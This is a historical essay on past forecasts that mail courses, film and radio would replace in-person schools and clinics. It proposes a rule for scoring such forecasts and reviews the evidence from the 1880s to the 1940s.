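# Forecasts that technology would replace in-person institutions: the record since the 1880s

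## What counts as displacement, and how to score a forecast of it

Since the late nineteenth century, people have predicted that new ways of sending words, pictures and voices would remove the need to gather in one place. Mokhtarian's *Telecommunications and Travel* traces the idea to the 1870s, when writers began to speculate that the telephone would replace some travel. From the 1880s onward, forecasters predicted that lessons by post, film, radio, television, computer or online course would replace the classroom and the campus, that video would replace the trip to the doctor, and that working from home would empty the office. Some forecasters now expect the same of artificial intelligence (AI).

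An in-person institution is an organisation, such as a school, clinic or office, whose service normally requires people to be in the same place. A displacement forecast is a prediction that a technology will take over most or all of what such an institution does.

Whether forecasts of this kind are judged to have come true depends a good deal on who scores them. Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, concluded that the record seems fine. The programmer Dan Luu then scored a different set of futurists in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* and reached the opposite conclusion. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and set John Naisbitt's predictions aside as too vague to score. Scorers can disagree even about one sentence. The novelist Robert Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than in fifty years. The scoring that Karnofsky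 discussed counted this as wrong, and a reader objected. People first orbited the Earth in 1961, so the answer depends on whether "space travel" means any crewed flight or journeys that ordinary people can buy.

### The bundle

Schools teach children and look after them while their parents work. *Back from the future(s)*, a 2020 OECD chapter on possible futures for schooling, lists what people value in schools: academic learning, personal and civic development, care, socialisation and certification. It adds that for many parents childcare and safety come first, especially when the children are young.

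A clinic provides a different mixture of services. A doctor talks with a patient who has a cough and judges what is wrong. The doctor may also listen to the chest, take blood, give an injection, sign a prescription or a sick note, and refer the patient to a hospital. Some of this needs only speech and a picture, while the rest needs hands, equipment or the legal authority of a licensed person.

An institution sells several services together as a bundle, and a technology may replace one of them without replacing the others. A recorded lesson can explain long division to a child at home, but an adult still has to be there, and somebody still has to certify what the child has learned. People also choose between whole bundles. Mokhtarian found that when people decide whether to go to a place or use the remote version, they weigh the quality of the experience and the chance to do several things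 on one trip, as well as the cost of the journey.

The OECD analysts borrow a related distinction from the education researcher Neil Selwyn, between school, the institution with its building, timetable and roles, and schooling, the teaching and learning that happens there. Pupils who follow the usual curriculum from home, with the usual teachers and examinations, still receive schooling but no longer attend school. That is displacement as defined here, even if the lessons are conventional. Technology has not displaced a school that drops its curriculum and timetable but still fills its classrooms every morning, even though the school has changed a great deal.

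### Four outcomes

When a technology arrives alongside an in-person institution, one of four things can follow.

- Elimination is the strongest outcome: the in-person institution disappears or survives only as a relic.
- Majority substitution means that more than half of the activity moves to the technology while the institution survives.
- Partial substitution means that a lasting share of the activity, under half, moves to the technology.
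- Addition means that people use the technology for needs the institution was not serving, and the institution loses little.

Here, "little" means one-twentieth of the activity. The figure is arbitrary, but no displacement forecast's success depends on it, because every such forecast is for more than half of the activity to be displaced.

A hypothetical evening college has 100,000 enrolments a year, 60,000 online and 40,000 in classrooms. If all 100,000 students sat in classrooms before the online courses began, a forecaster who said that online courses would take over most evening teaching was right, and one who said that evening colleges would vanish was wrong. But if the college used to have only 40,000 students, all in classrooms, and the 60,000 online could never have attended in person, the technology has displaced nobody and both forecasters were wrong, even though the present-day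 figures are the same.

Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017) measured this difference in medicine, using insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for more than 300,000 patients. They estimated that, when people used a commercial service to consult a doctor remotely about coughs, colds and similar infections, 12 per cent of the visits replaced a visit to another provider and 88 per cent were new use. A rapid review, *The current state of telehealth evidence* (2018), found that the share of visits to such services that replaced other visits ranged from 12 to 85 per cent across studies.

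Across this range, the remote share of visits is a very poor guide to how many in-person visits a clinic has lost. A hypothetical clinic would have had 1,000 in-person visits in a year without remote care, and its patients make 100 remote visits. If 12 of those replaced a trip, the clinic has 988 in-person visits, a loss of 1.2 per cent, and remote visits make up 9.2 per cent of the total. If 85 replaced a trip, the loss is 8.5 per cent, about seven times as large, but the remote share rises only to 9.9 per cent.

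The remote share of all visits sets an upper limit on the true loss of in-person visits. Let *N* be the number of visits that would have happened in person without the technology, *d* the number of those that it replaced, and *n* the number of remote visits that are new. The true loss is *d*/*N*, and the remote share is (*d* + *n*)/(*N* + *n*), which is never smaller than the true loss as long as each remote visit replaces at most one trip. If the remote share is below half, the technology has replaced less than half of in-person visits, however many remote visits were new. If the remote share is above half, we need to know how many were new to tell whether it has replaced most in-person visits.

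Counting the wrong unit can also mislead. If 60 of an office's 100 employees work at home two days in every five, most of the staff are home workers, but 24 per cent of working days are worked at home. Days are the better measure because they show how much of the activity has moved.

When displacement is measured can also change the result. Mokhtarian sorts the effects of telecommunications on travel into substitution, generation of new travel, modification and neutrality, and expects several to occur at once. Substitution tends to be quick and direct, so it shows up in short studies of a single use. New travel comes later and by indirect routes. All the evaluations of home working that Mokhtarian reviewed found a net reduction in travel, whereas studies of all communication and travel appeared to find that the two grew together. A first-year trial is therefore poor evidence about an outcome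 forecast for twenty years ahead.

### Using a technology and being replaced by it

Many confident predictions about schools and clinics were not displacement forecasts. Selwyn's summary, which the OECD analysts repeat, separates three views of technology and teachers. In the first, machines take over paperwork and give teachers better tools. In the second, teachers remain but shift from directing lessons to designing and supporting them. In the third, automated teaching sharply reduces the number of teachers and the traditional teacher disappears. Only the third is a displacement forecast. "Every classroom will have a screen by 1970" is a forecast of use, and it can come true while every pupil still goes to school. Confusing use with displacement distorts the record in both directions, since a forecaster of replacement can cite widespread use as vindication, and a critic can quote a forecast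 of use as though it had predicted replacement.

### The scoring rule

To score a displacement forecast, write down six things.

1. Who made it, and when.
2. What that person stood to gain, for example sales, investment, a grant or an audience. This never changes the mark, but it permits a comparison between interested and disinterested forecasters.
3. Which institution the forecaster named, and in which country. A claim about American universities says nothing of Indian ones.
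4. What share of the activity the forecaster claimed would move.
5. The due date, by which the outcome should have happened.
6. The best measured outcome at that date, as a share of the activity and as one of the four outcomes.

A forecast is a hit if the technology had taken at least the claimed share by the due date, and a miss otherwise. A forecast that comes true late is still a miss, but the score should include the year it came true, because being ten years early is a different error from being wrong altogether. Decline from other causes does not count, so a village school that closes because there are too few children has not been displaced by television.

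Few old forecasts are detailed enough to fill in all six lines. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasting for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in 2019, concluded that past exercises teach less than one would hope, chiefly because forecasters worded their claims loosely and rarely stated how sure they were. A 1964 forecast, for example, predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, or millions or billions. Muehlhauser accepts that an imprecise forecast can still be scored when every reasonable reading leads to the same answer, and that principle settles most of the hard cases here.

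A forecast that a technology would "replace" teachers or make the office "obsolete", with no number, counts as a prediction of majority substitution, the weakest outcome that is still displacement. If that did not happen, the forecast is a miss on any reading. Words such as "transform" or "revolutionise" get no score because they fit none of the four outcomes. A statement that a technology "could" replace doctors also gets no score, because no outcome can contradict it.

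Rough dates also get a generous reading, so "within a generation" means thirty years and "soon" means twenty. A forecast with no date can never fail, so it isn't counted as a hit or a miss, but it stays on the list with a note of where things stood in December 2026. Any rate that includes undated forecasts should appear next to the rate without them.

A condition on a forecast counts in scoring only if the forecaster stated it. Experts often treat their forecasts as applying only in normal times, so that a war or a slump cancels them. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the United States defence research agency, treat such unstated assumptions as one cause of overconfidence, since wars and slumps are part of the future the expert set out to predict.

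Even a clearly worded forecast can be impossible to score if the data conflict. For a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, researchers working for Open Philanthropy found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15. When sources conflict, both figures are recorded, and the forecast is scored only if both give the same score. Careful scoring cannot recover a forecaster's confidence if it was never stated. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they claimed to be 50 per cent sure and a bad one if they claimed 90.

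### An invented forecast, scored

Suppose that in 2000, in an imaginary country, the head of a company that sells video equipment announced that video would replace most visits to the family doctor within fifteen years.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Forecaster and year | Head of a video equipment company, 2000 |
| Stake | Sales of the equipment |
| Institution | Family doctors' clinics in one country |
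| Share claimed | "Most" visits, so more than 50 per cent |
| Due date | 2015 |
| Measured outcome | 104 million visits in person and 16 million by video |
| Mark | Miss; the outcome is addition |

Video accounted for 16 million of 120 million visits, or 13.3 per cent. At most that share moved from clinics to video, which is far below half, so the forecast failed. Classifying the outcome also requires knowing how many video visits replaced a trip to the clinic. According to a survey, a quarter did, or 4 million. Without video there would have been 108 million in-person visits, so clinics lost 3.7 per cent of their visits, which is less than one-twentieth.

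The company might reply that by 2015 nine in ten clinics owned its equipment and more than half of all patients had used it at least once. Both claims could be true, but they would support a forecast that the equipment would be widely used, and the company's head did not make that forecast.

If there were instead 70 million visits by video and 50 million in person, video would have 58 per cent of visits, and the ceiling would no longer settle whether the forecast was right. If half of the video visits replaced a trip, the clinics lost 35 million of the 85 million visits they would otherwise have had, or 41 per cent, which is partial substitution and still a miss. If six in seven did, the clinics lost 60 million of 110 million, or 55 per cent, and the forecast is a hit. If the company's head had named 2040, it would be too early to score the forecast.

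### Base rates and the outside view

Scoring many forecasts lets us calculate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new case to learn from. Taking the outside view means judging a case by how similar cases turned out before considering its particular features. Kahneman and Tversky described this in 1977 as the "external approach". *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) developed the contrast with the "inside view", in which people treat their problem as unique and neglect past statistics.

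Kahneman liked to illustrate the contrast with a failure of his own. His team was writing a school textbook, and he asked each member to write down privately how long the work would take. He recalled in the McKinsey Quarterly that the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert about similar groups. According to Collins's teaching notes, *The outside view*, the expert replied that about 40 per cent had never finished, that the others had all taken between seven and ten years, and that the present team was slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody used it. The expert had known how the other teams fared but had still written down an estimate close to everyone else's.

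A forecaster who takes the outside view can still allow for what is special about a case. Kahneman and Tversky describe a publisher who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, so they convert his 80 into a score on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfection: 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. His estimate should then lie 0.6 of the way from the average to his hunch, which is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. With a score of 0, he should forecast the average of 4,000. A prediction that clinics will close is a yes-or-no claim, so this formula does not apply exactly, but the forecaster should still start at the base rate and move away from it only as far as their skill at telling such cases apart justifies.

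Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that they had not tested the procedure systematically, and they warned that long-range forecasters always lack directly relevant data, because the outcomes that matter lie in the distant future. When cases look too different to compare, they suggest measuring a different quantity. For example, two unlike engineering projects can be compared by the percentage by which each overran its budget, rather than by total cost. Similarly, the scoring rule compares a postal course with a video consultation by claimed share, date and measured result, though they have little else in common.

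Choosing the reference class requires judgement. Kahneman and Tversky point out that, for a new book, the class of all hardback novels provides plenty of data about books that may be nothing like it, while the class of books by the same author may be too small to include a result like the one the new book will have. Someone asking whether AI will replace clinics faces the same trade-off between using all displacement forecasts and using only the few that concern medicine.

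The list of forecasts may also be skewed. Muehlhauser observed that people who think long-range forecasting works tend to cite a few predictions that look prescient, while people who think it hopeless cite a few that failed badly. A fair reference class has to include services that did shrink, whether or not anyone famous predicted it. It also has to avoid counting one event many times. If ten people predicted that the same schools would disappear by the same year, their ten scores all depend on one outcome, so a base rate needs a count of cases as well as a count of forecasts.

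## Teaching by mail, 1880s to 1930s

William Rainey Harper, a Hebrew teacher who later became the founding president of the University of Chicago, made an early and often-quoted forecast about teaching at a distance. In the mid-1880s he taught ancient languages by post for Chautauqua, an adult-education movement that had begun as a summer assembly for Sunday-school teachers in New York State. John Heyl Vincent, who led the movement, asked him to explain and defend the method, and printed his reply in *The Chautauqua Movement* (copyright 1885, published 1886). Harper ended the reply by predicting that the work done by correspondence would one day exceed the work done in the classrooms of academies and colleges, and that students reciting by post would "far outnumber those who make oral recitations".

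Stroup's *American Correspondence Schools in Context* quotes only the half of the forecast about student numbers, taking it from a 1950s history of adult education. The other half, about the amount of work done, matters because by the 1920s the number of students and the amount of work they did had diverged.

Two pages before the prediction, Harper asked whether anyone in the movement wanted correspondence to replace oral teaching, and answered with "a most emphatic No". The college admitted only people whose age, poverty, work or circumstances kept them out of a classroom. Harper was therefore predicting that so many new students would study at home that they would outnumber those in classrooms. He also had a stake in the outcome. R. S. Holmes wrote in The Chautauquan, the movement's magazine, in February 1885 that the dean of its Hebrew department, who was Harper, had about 700 correspondence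 students.

### How a course worked

Harper's students received a printed sheet every week. It listed the chapters to translate and the grammar to learn, explained points that students often misunderstood, and ended with an examination paper. For a lesson on Caesar, the student translated some chapters into English and a list of English sentences into Latin, explained the difficult constructions and the historical references, and mailed the work back with any questions. The teacher corrected the errors, answered the questions and returned the paper.

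A year's course had forty of these lessons. A classroom student would attend 160 to 180 recitations in the same subject, sessions in which the teacher questioned the class aloud. Harper estimated that one written lesson took as much work as three or four oral ones. He acknowledged that students at home lost the teacher's personal influence and the company of a class, among other things. He added that interruptions were frequent and that the discouragement they caused was "a most serious difficulty".

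The International Correspondence Schools (ICS) of Scranton, Pennsylvania, turned teaching by mail into an industry. Thomas J. Foster, a newspaper publisher, founded the first school in 1891 to teach mining, after the state began to require mine foremen to pass a safety examination. ICS soon added engineering, drafting, telephone work and hundreds of other courses. Vidart (2025), in *Learning by Mail*, attributes part of its growth to textbooks written in plain English for students without a teacher present. One drawing lesson from 1898 included pictures of how to hold the compass.

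The historian James Watkinson, quoted by Stroup, describes scores of women, seated five abreast, checking students' answers "in assembly-line fashion" before the men in charge of each subject reviewed them. The full architecture course cost about $120 in 1906, roughly a quarter of an unskilled worker's annual wage, and most students paid in monthly instalments.

### Headcount and work done

ICS had 115 students in its first year. By 1910 it had enrolled 1.36 million people in total, and by 1940 more than 4 million. Stroup takes Watkinson's figure of 4 million as the total for all American correspondence schools over those fifty years. That seems too low, because the educator J. S. Noffsinger, who surveyed the schools in 1926, estimated that between 1.75 and 2 million people were studying by post at the same time.

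American colleges and universities then had about 941,000 students, so correspondence students outnumbered them by roughly two to one. By 1931 Noffsinger was director of the National Home Study Council, the schools' trade association, and he put the number of correspondence students at 1.25 million, which he said was still about twice the number in residence. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Mail Order Education* (1931) doubted that the ratio was that high but accepted that correspondence students were more numerous. If Noffsinger counted the same way both times, correspondence enrolment had fallen by more than a quarter in about five years.

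Measured against colleges alone, the half of Harper's forecast about student numbers came true within about forty years. But Harper had also included academies, the secondary schools of his day. Public high schools had more than four million pupils by 1930, and with them included, classroom students well outnumbered correspondence students.

The half of the forecast about the amount of work was far off. John Jesse Clark, dean of the ICS faculty, reported that in the year to May 1906 its instructors corrected 517,849 lesson papers, 192,739 drawings and 6,364 phonograph recordings from language students. Clark counted 455,220 active students, so the average student sent in about 1.6 pieces of work that year, compared with the forty that Harper's courses required. An ICS paper may have covered more ground than one of Harper's weekly lessons, but almost certainly not 25 times as much.

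If all 2 million of Noffsinger's students worked at the ICS rate, they sent in about 3.2 million pieces of work a year. Counted as four oral recitations each, the top of Harper's range, these equal 12.6 million recitations. The 941,000 college students, at 160 recitations each in one subject, made about 150 million, or twelve times as many, and most of them took several subjects. This calculation is rough, because the ICS rate is twenty years older than the headcount and may not fit other schools, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

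Most people who enrolled did not get far. In 1908 ICS published a register of the students who had made enough progress by August 1907. Technical students qualified by finishing a subject or ten drawing plates, and other students by finishing a third of their course. The register listed 107,239 names worldwide, 17.8 per cent of the 601,800 enrolments. Those figures leave out people who took single subjects or asked not to appear. Clark gives a similar figure for 1906, when 16.6 per cent of active students had completed at least a third of their course. The pattern lasted as long as the courses did and later recurred in free online courses. In 1972 the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that most veterans who used federal benefits to take correspondence courses did not finish them.

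Harper gave no date for his forecast, so under the scoring rule it is neither a hit nor a miss. Few American students were learning by mail in December 2026, so the forecast had not come true by then unless online courses count as correspondence.

### What students gained

The minority who kept going seem to have benefited. Daniela Vidart, an economist at the University of Connecticut, digitised the 1908 register and looked for its students in the US censuses of 1900 and 1910. The register had 96,959 students in the United States, 95 per cent of them men. Vidart found 45,030 of these students in a census by matching names and places. Vidart then connected men's entries in the two censuses using links built largely from family trees on a genealogy website. The analysis covers 43,243 men.

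The method is an event study, which arranges people by the time since some event, in this case enrolment. Suppose two similar men live in the same county in 1900. One enrolled in 1895, and the other will enrol in 1901. If the first is likelier to have a technical job, the method attributes the difference to the course. Vidart estimates this for every gap from seven years before enrolment to ten years after:

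*Y* = Σ *β*(τ) · 1[*t* − *e* = τ] + county and year effects + *θX* + error

*Y* is 1 if the man has a given kind of job in census year *t* and 0 if not, *e* is the year he enrolled, and *X* stands for his age, race and broad subject of study. Each *β*(τ) is the difference in the chance of having that job between τ years after enrolling and the year before enrolling.

The estimate is sound only if men who had already enrolled would otherwise have had the same careers as men who were about to enrol. Vidart found no upward drift in the years before enrolment, which supports this. But the data are thin, because every observation from before enrolment comes from the 1900 census (everyone in the register had enrolled by 1907) and no man appears more than twice. Using the 1900 census alone gave similar results.

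Vidart (2026) found, in the revised National Bureau of Economic Research version of *Learning by Mail*, that enrolment raised a man's chance of working in a professional or technical occupation by 6 to 10 percentage points within 2 to 10 years. The estimate in the 2025 draft was 5 to 8 points within 3 to 10 years, plus 2 to 3 points for clerical, sales and other white-collar jobs. In the revised version, most of the gain came in the occupations the men had trained for, and ICS accounted for 1.3 to 2.1 per cent of all men in professional and technical work by 1910.

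These gains are for men who got far enough to enter the register. If the other 82 per cent of students gained nothing, the average gain across everyone who enrolled was 1 to 2 points.

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in the 1915 Iowa census that men who had finished high school were 25.1 percentage points more likely to have white-collar jobs than men who had only started it. From this, Vidart estimates in the draft that a correspondence course was about one-third as effective as finishing high school. The comparison is loose, since men who finished high school probably had other advantages over those who left.

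Correspondence courses may have taken some students away from classrooms. Vidart's first 2026 version reported that the gains were greatest among younger students who used the courses in place of high school. The revised version emphasises people whom conventional schools could not serve, for whom the courses did not replace a classroom. Vidart also found that, up to 1900, ICS enrolment grew 24 percentage points a year faster in cities with a high school than in cities without one. After 1900 that lead shrank by 21 points, to about 3. Vidart infers that public high schools reduced the demand for courses by post, though enrolment might also have slowed in those cities because the keenest students there had already signed up.

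Cannella (2023), in *Mail Delivery and Access to Higher Education*, studied the correspondence courses that Harper's University of Chicago offered from its early years. When the postal service began delivering letters to people's homes, enrolment in the courses rose, and it rose more among women, who had fewer chances to attend a college. Meanwhile, the share of young Americans who earned a high school diploma rose from 6 per cent in 1900 to 30 per cent in 1930. Nobody recorded what each student would have done without the mail courses, so it is uncertain how many would otherwise have studied in person. But the evidence fits the view that the courses reached additional students much better than it fits any form of displacement of in-person teaching.

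### Fraud and federal aid

In 1885 Holmes warned in *The Chautauquan* that the demand for lessons by post would attract incompetent teachers who wanted the money, and that their failures would discredit the rest. Hampel (2009), in *The National Home Study Council, 1926-1942*, describes a similar problem. Unethical practices damaged the schools' reputation as enrolment soared, and in 1926 the prominent schools set up the council to fight sham competitors. Its members knew that they also had to change their own advertising, selling and debt collection.

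Federal student aid later gave dishonest schools a new source of income. In 1990 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on trade schools that enrolled students largely to collect their federal grants and loans. Congress responded with the 50 percent rule, part of the Higher Education Amendments of 1992. It made a college ineligible for federal student aid if more than half of its courses were taught by correspondence, or if half or more of its students took such courses. Harper's college at Chautauqua would have failed both tests. In 2006 Congress exempted online courses from the rule but kept it for courses by post.

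## Film and radio in schools and colleges, 1911 to 1945

Between 1911 and 1925, the inventor Thomas Edison, whose company made some of the first motion pictures, told several interviewers that film would remake the public schools. Writers on education still quote him, usually from a shortened text. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces his statements to the magazines that first printed them.

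### Edison and the textbook

In July 1911 Edison boasted that, with moving pictures, he could teach a class more accurate geography in half an hour than a teacher could in a month. But he forecast only that film would "largely supplement" print and would serve for many elementary subjects, and he imagined children waiting on the school steps for the door to open.

By November he was promising to teach "everything, from mathematics to morality" through little dramas, which he would rent to schools for eight dollars a week. "You couldn't hire much of a teacher for eight dollars a week," he remarked. This comparison is the closest he came to offering film in place of a teacher, though he did say schools could do without truant officers, because every child would want to come.

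In March 1912 Thomas Edison had a list of about 4,000 subjects and meant to film them all. That November he described an eight-year course, starting in the primary grades, and said he would try to do away with schoolbooks. He expected teachers to stay, with film freeing them from the "monotonous treadmill" of their work. In July 1913 he said that books would soon be obsolete in the public schools and that the school system would be completely changed "inside of ten years".

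Thomas Edison renewed his forecast around the time it was due to come true. In about 1922 The Educational Screen, a magazine about teaching with pictures, quoted him as putting the educational film "about ten years from now, maybe". Its editors welcomed the new moderation and called his old claim about textbooks a "pompous absurdity". But in November 1922 he again said that film would largely or entirely replace textbooks within a few years. He said schools got about 2 per cent efficiency out of books and could get 100 per cent out of film, but did not explain how he had measured either. The historian Larry Cuban opened a chapter with this passage in 1986, and most later writers have copied it from him.

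In Collier's magazine in February 1925, Edison admitted that entertainment had so far won and that he had lost interest when educators failed to respond. He then predicted that in ten years textbooks, as the principal medium of teaching, would be as obsolete as the horse and carriage. The ten years of 1913 had simply started again. (A reprint, Edison's *Missed Opportunity*, dates the interview to 1921, which would bring the due date forward to 1931.)

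Edison stood to gain because he planned to rent out the films. He often made his predictions while promoting the Home Kinetoscope, his home projector.

These statements are about replacing textbooks, which are not an in-person institution, so none of them is a displacement forecast as defined here. In every version children still go to school, and where he mentions the teacher's future, the teacher remains. As forecasts about textbooks, they were wrong in 1923 and again in 1935. The introduction to Darrow's *Radio the Assistant Teacher* (1932) assumes that a school without books would seem most unusual, and the university radio courses of the 1920s and 1930s came with set textbooks.

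An interview in Educational Film Magazine in the early 1920s went further than most forecasts, predicting that pictures would become "practically the sole teaching method" and that teachers would no longer explain anything at the blackboard. Pupils would still go to school, though, arriving early and scrambling for good seats.

### The films schools had

Edison never finished his eight-year course. Businesses made some of the films offered to schools, to serve their own interests. The Ford company was advertising its Ford Educational Weekly to teachers by 1920. William Jamison, who had worked with Edison throughout his film years, recalled in The Educational Screen in 1943 that the Edison studio made a film in 1914 to advertise Skinner's silks and satins. The film included a short study of the silkworm, and Jamison thought Edison had seen the opportunities for popular teaching through jobs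 like this one.

Film was also awkward to use. A school needed a projector, a dark room, and a film that matched that week's lesson. The ordinary film stock of the time burned fiercely, and slow-burning film in a narrow, cheaper format did not go on sale until 1923. Edison evidently expected objections about fire and eye strain, because he assured an interviewer in 1912 that his films would cause neither. In 1939, Harry Wise published a book on his experiment in teaching American history with films, and he called them "an aid" in its title.

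### What Iowa told the regulator

The most quoted forecast about radio comes from the State University of Iowa. In 1927 the university wrote that it was "no imaginary dream" to picture the school of tomorrow as an entirely different institution because of radio. *Station WSUI and the Early Days of Instructional Radio* (Pittman, 1986) traces the sentence to an application to the Federal Radio Commission, which then licensed American stations. The university was asking for permission to broadcast at higher power, so it had reason to sound hopeful.

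The sentence gets no score because it contains no claim that radio would replace the school and no estimate of how much teaching would move or when. At the station's opening in 1924, the university's president, Walter Jessup, had said more plainly that he wanted to share the university's teaching with citizens outside its walls, which would add to in-person teaching rather than replace it.

Iowa's first radio courses for credit drew 80 students in the spring of 1925 and 87 in each of the next two semesters. Enrolment then fell to 62, then 42, and in the autumn of 1927 to 14. A third course offered that autumn attracted nobody. The university did not manage to organise another such programme.

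### The college stations

Iowa kept its station, but most institutions lost theirs. For *Education's Own Stations*, Frost (1937) searched the federal files and wrote to every institution he could trace. He counted 202 broadcasting licences granted to 168 educational institutions between 1921 and 1936. The government granted 73 of these licences in 1922. On 1 January 1937 the institutions held 38. Of the 164 licences they had lost, 50 had lasted less than a year and 109 less than three years.

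Many educators blamed the commission, which Congress created in February 1927, and the commercial stations that wanted the same frequencies for the losses. Frost's yearly figures only partly support them. Institutions lost 94 of the 164 licences by the end of 1926, before the commission existed, including 37 in 1925, the worst year. The complaint fits the later losses better, since institutions lost 23 licences in 1928, the year the commission reassigned the country's frequencies.

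In 1932 the commission gave the Senate its own tally. It had licensed 95 educational institutions since February 1927, of which 44 were still broadcasting on 1 January 1932. Another 23 had handed their licences to commercial operators, 18 had given up, and the commission had deleted 10 for cause. Frost's tables imply that institutions held 49 licences at that date, so the two counts roughly agree.

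The commission described the 23 transfers and 18 closures as voluntary, which college broadcasters found hard to accept. Nebraska Wesleyan University won a costly case against WOW, a commercial station that wanted its frequency, but the rules allowed WOW to try again shortly afterwards. The university sold its station for less than the equipment was worth. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3*, by the historian Eugene Leach, quotes a programme director in Arkansas whose station had been left with unusable hours. The director wrote that the commission cut off a station's head, arms and legs and then "allows us to die a natural death".

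Other stations lacked money. Antioch College in Ohio shut down its transmitter in 1927 because reception was bad, the audience was small, and the college could not afford the new equipment the commission required. Alabama Polytechnic Institute stopped broadcasting in 1932, when the state owed many of its school staff more than a year's salary.

In 1930 nine organisations formed the National Committee on Education by Radio, which wanted Congress to reserve 15 per cent of all channels for educators and government agencies. A rival council, backed by the Carnegie Corporation and the NBC network, urged colleges to accept free time on commercial stations instead. Its director, Levering Tyson, thought that educators had failed on the air because they were too lethargic or obtuse to learn the medium, according to Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 2*. His council depended on the networks for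 airtime, which is a reason to discount his opinion. In January 1935 the Federal Communications Commission advised Congress against reserving any fixed share.

### Courses for credit

Radio courses for academic credit are a better test of displacement than the loss of college licences, because a student could in principle take one instead of going to a class. Most college stations broadcast farm news, music and football. In *Radio Extension Courses Broadcast for Credit*, Atkinson (1941) found 13 institutions that had tried credit courses, beginning with the Massachusetts extension division in 1923 and ending with the University of Akron in 1939. He had records for 12 of them, which broadcast 140 courses in total, including 37 in English and literature, 19 in foreign languages, 16 in psychology and only 4 in science.

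Atkinson counted 9,399 enrolments across the whole country over eighteen years, and estimated that the total was still under 10,000 with two missing institutions added. That is about 1 per cent of the number of students attending American colleges in 1926 alone. Massachusetts accounted for 85 per cent of the recorded enrolments, and few of its students wanted the credit. Atkinson estimated that about a fifth of all those enrolled received it, but the proportion varied enormously.

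| Institution | Period | Enrolments | Received credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts extension division | 1923 to 1936 | 7,952 | 8 per cent |
| State University of Iowa | 1925 to 1927 | 372 | 73 per cent |
| University of California | 1927 | 65 | 55 per cent |
| University of Hawaii | five years | 156 | 91 per cent |
| University of Akron | 1939 | 15 | 33 per cent |

The Massachusetts courses cost a dollar, and the most popular, on contemporary American literature, enrolled 632 people in 1924. After 1930 only one course reached a hundred enrollments. In the academic year 1940–41 the United States had only one radio course for credit, and no students enrolled in it.

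Akron's radio course had sixteen fifteen-minute broadcasts, equivalent to two weeks of campus lectures. The rest was reading, written assignments and an examination. Harlan Hamilton, who taught it, concluded that broadcasts serious enough for a college course would bore general listeners, and that those general listeners enjoyed would be little help to students. He thought radio could assist classroom teaching but doubted that it could often replace it.

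### Why the courses failed

Commercial pressure certainly ended some radio courses. The Boston station WBZ sold more and more of its airtime until it could no longer give Massachusetts regular afternoon or evening slots. In Nebraska, a network's sponsored programme pushed a university course off the air after students had enrolled. But the Massachusetts courses had been short of students for several years before WBZ withdrew, and Iowa, which owned its transmitter, gave up its courses before Massachusetts or Nebraska did.

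Poor or scarce receivers explain some early failures. The University of Kansas dropped its credit courses after half a year in 1925 because reception was unreliable. A Colorado college abandoned a course for rural teachers in 1930, before the first broadcast, because very few rural schools had a set. But receivers cannot explain the decline in enrolments, which fell as receivers improved. If anything, better radio contributed to the decline. Picking up a distant station was a feat in the early days, and listeners weren't choosy, but by the 1930s professors were competing with expensive drama.

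Weak demand for credit is the best explanation. Iowa's extension director found in 1926 that his radio students averaged over fifty years of age. Iowa offered too few courses for anyone to earn a whole degree by radio, and its rules would have forbidden it anyway. The low price made little difference. Time magazine reported in 1925 that courses costing $200 to $600 on campus cost about $60 by radio, yet Iowa's enrolment never passed 87. Ohio State University's radio college, which gave no credit for listening, had 42,091 enrolments between 1934 and 1941, and the university's station director said few of those listeners cared about credit of any kind.

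People who needed the credit and could not get to a class finished their courses. Hawaii's students were largely teachers, many of them on the smaller islands. Clifford Lideen, an Iowa student who came back from the First World War severely disabled, completed his degree by radio from his bed in 1925.

The universities gave their staff little reason to continue. An Iowa professor received twelve dollars for preparing a course and fifty cents for each assignment marked, and the work did not count towards promotion. By January 1928 the organiser, Helen Williams, could not recruit any lecturers.

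Atkinson's own view was harsher. He wrote that professors were dull and that students wanted grades, degrees and company more than knowledge. His second complaint implies that radio could deliver only the knowledge, which was not what most students were paying for.

### Schools of the air

Radio did much better in the classroom. A "school of the air" broadcast series of lessons for particular grades during school hours, with printed guides for teachers. The Ohio School of the Air, which began in January 1929, soon had more than 100,000 regular listeners in 22 states. In 1932 Education by Radio, the bulletin of the committee that wanted reserved channels, looked forward to a single broadcast health lesson for more than 5,000 seventh-grade pupils. The forecast was about radio's use, and audiences of this size did arrive. By 1937 the bulletin was reporting more than 50,000 weekly listeners for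 the school of the air in one city, Rochester.

At their peak, the radio networks' broadcasts reached about two million pupils, or 7 per cent of American schoolchildren. At least 600,000 of them listened to NBC's *Music Appreciation Hour*, which the conductor Walter Damrosch presented from 1928. Researchers found that its listeners learned no more than pupils who had similar music lessons without radio, although they became more interested in classical music. Damrosch never meant the broadcasts to replace the local teacher, and said that they would fail in their purpose without one.

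Researchers at Ohio State University concluded in the mid-1940s that radio was still a "step-child of education", because school broadcasts had never reached more than a tenth of pupils. That low reach is fair evidence against forecasts that radio would take over teaching, but it is a poor measure of broadcasts intended to fill particular gaps. Some of those broadcasts lasted for decades.

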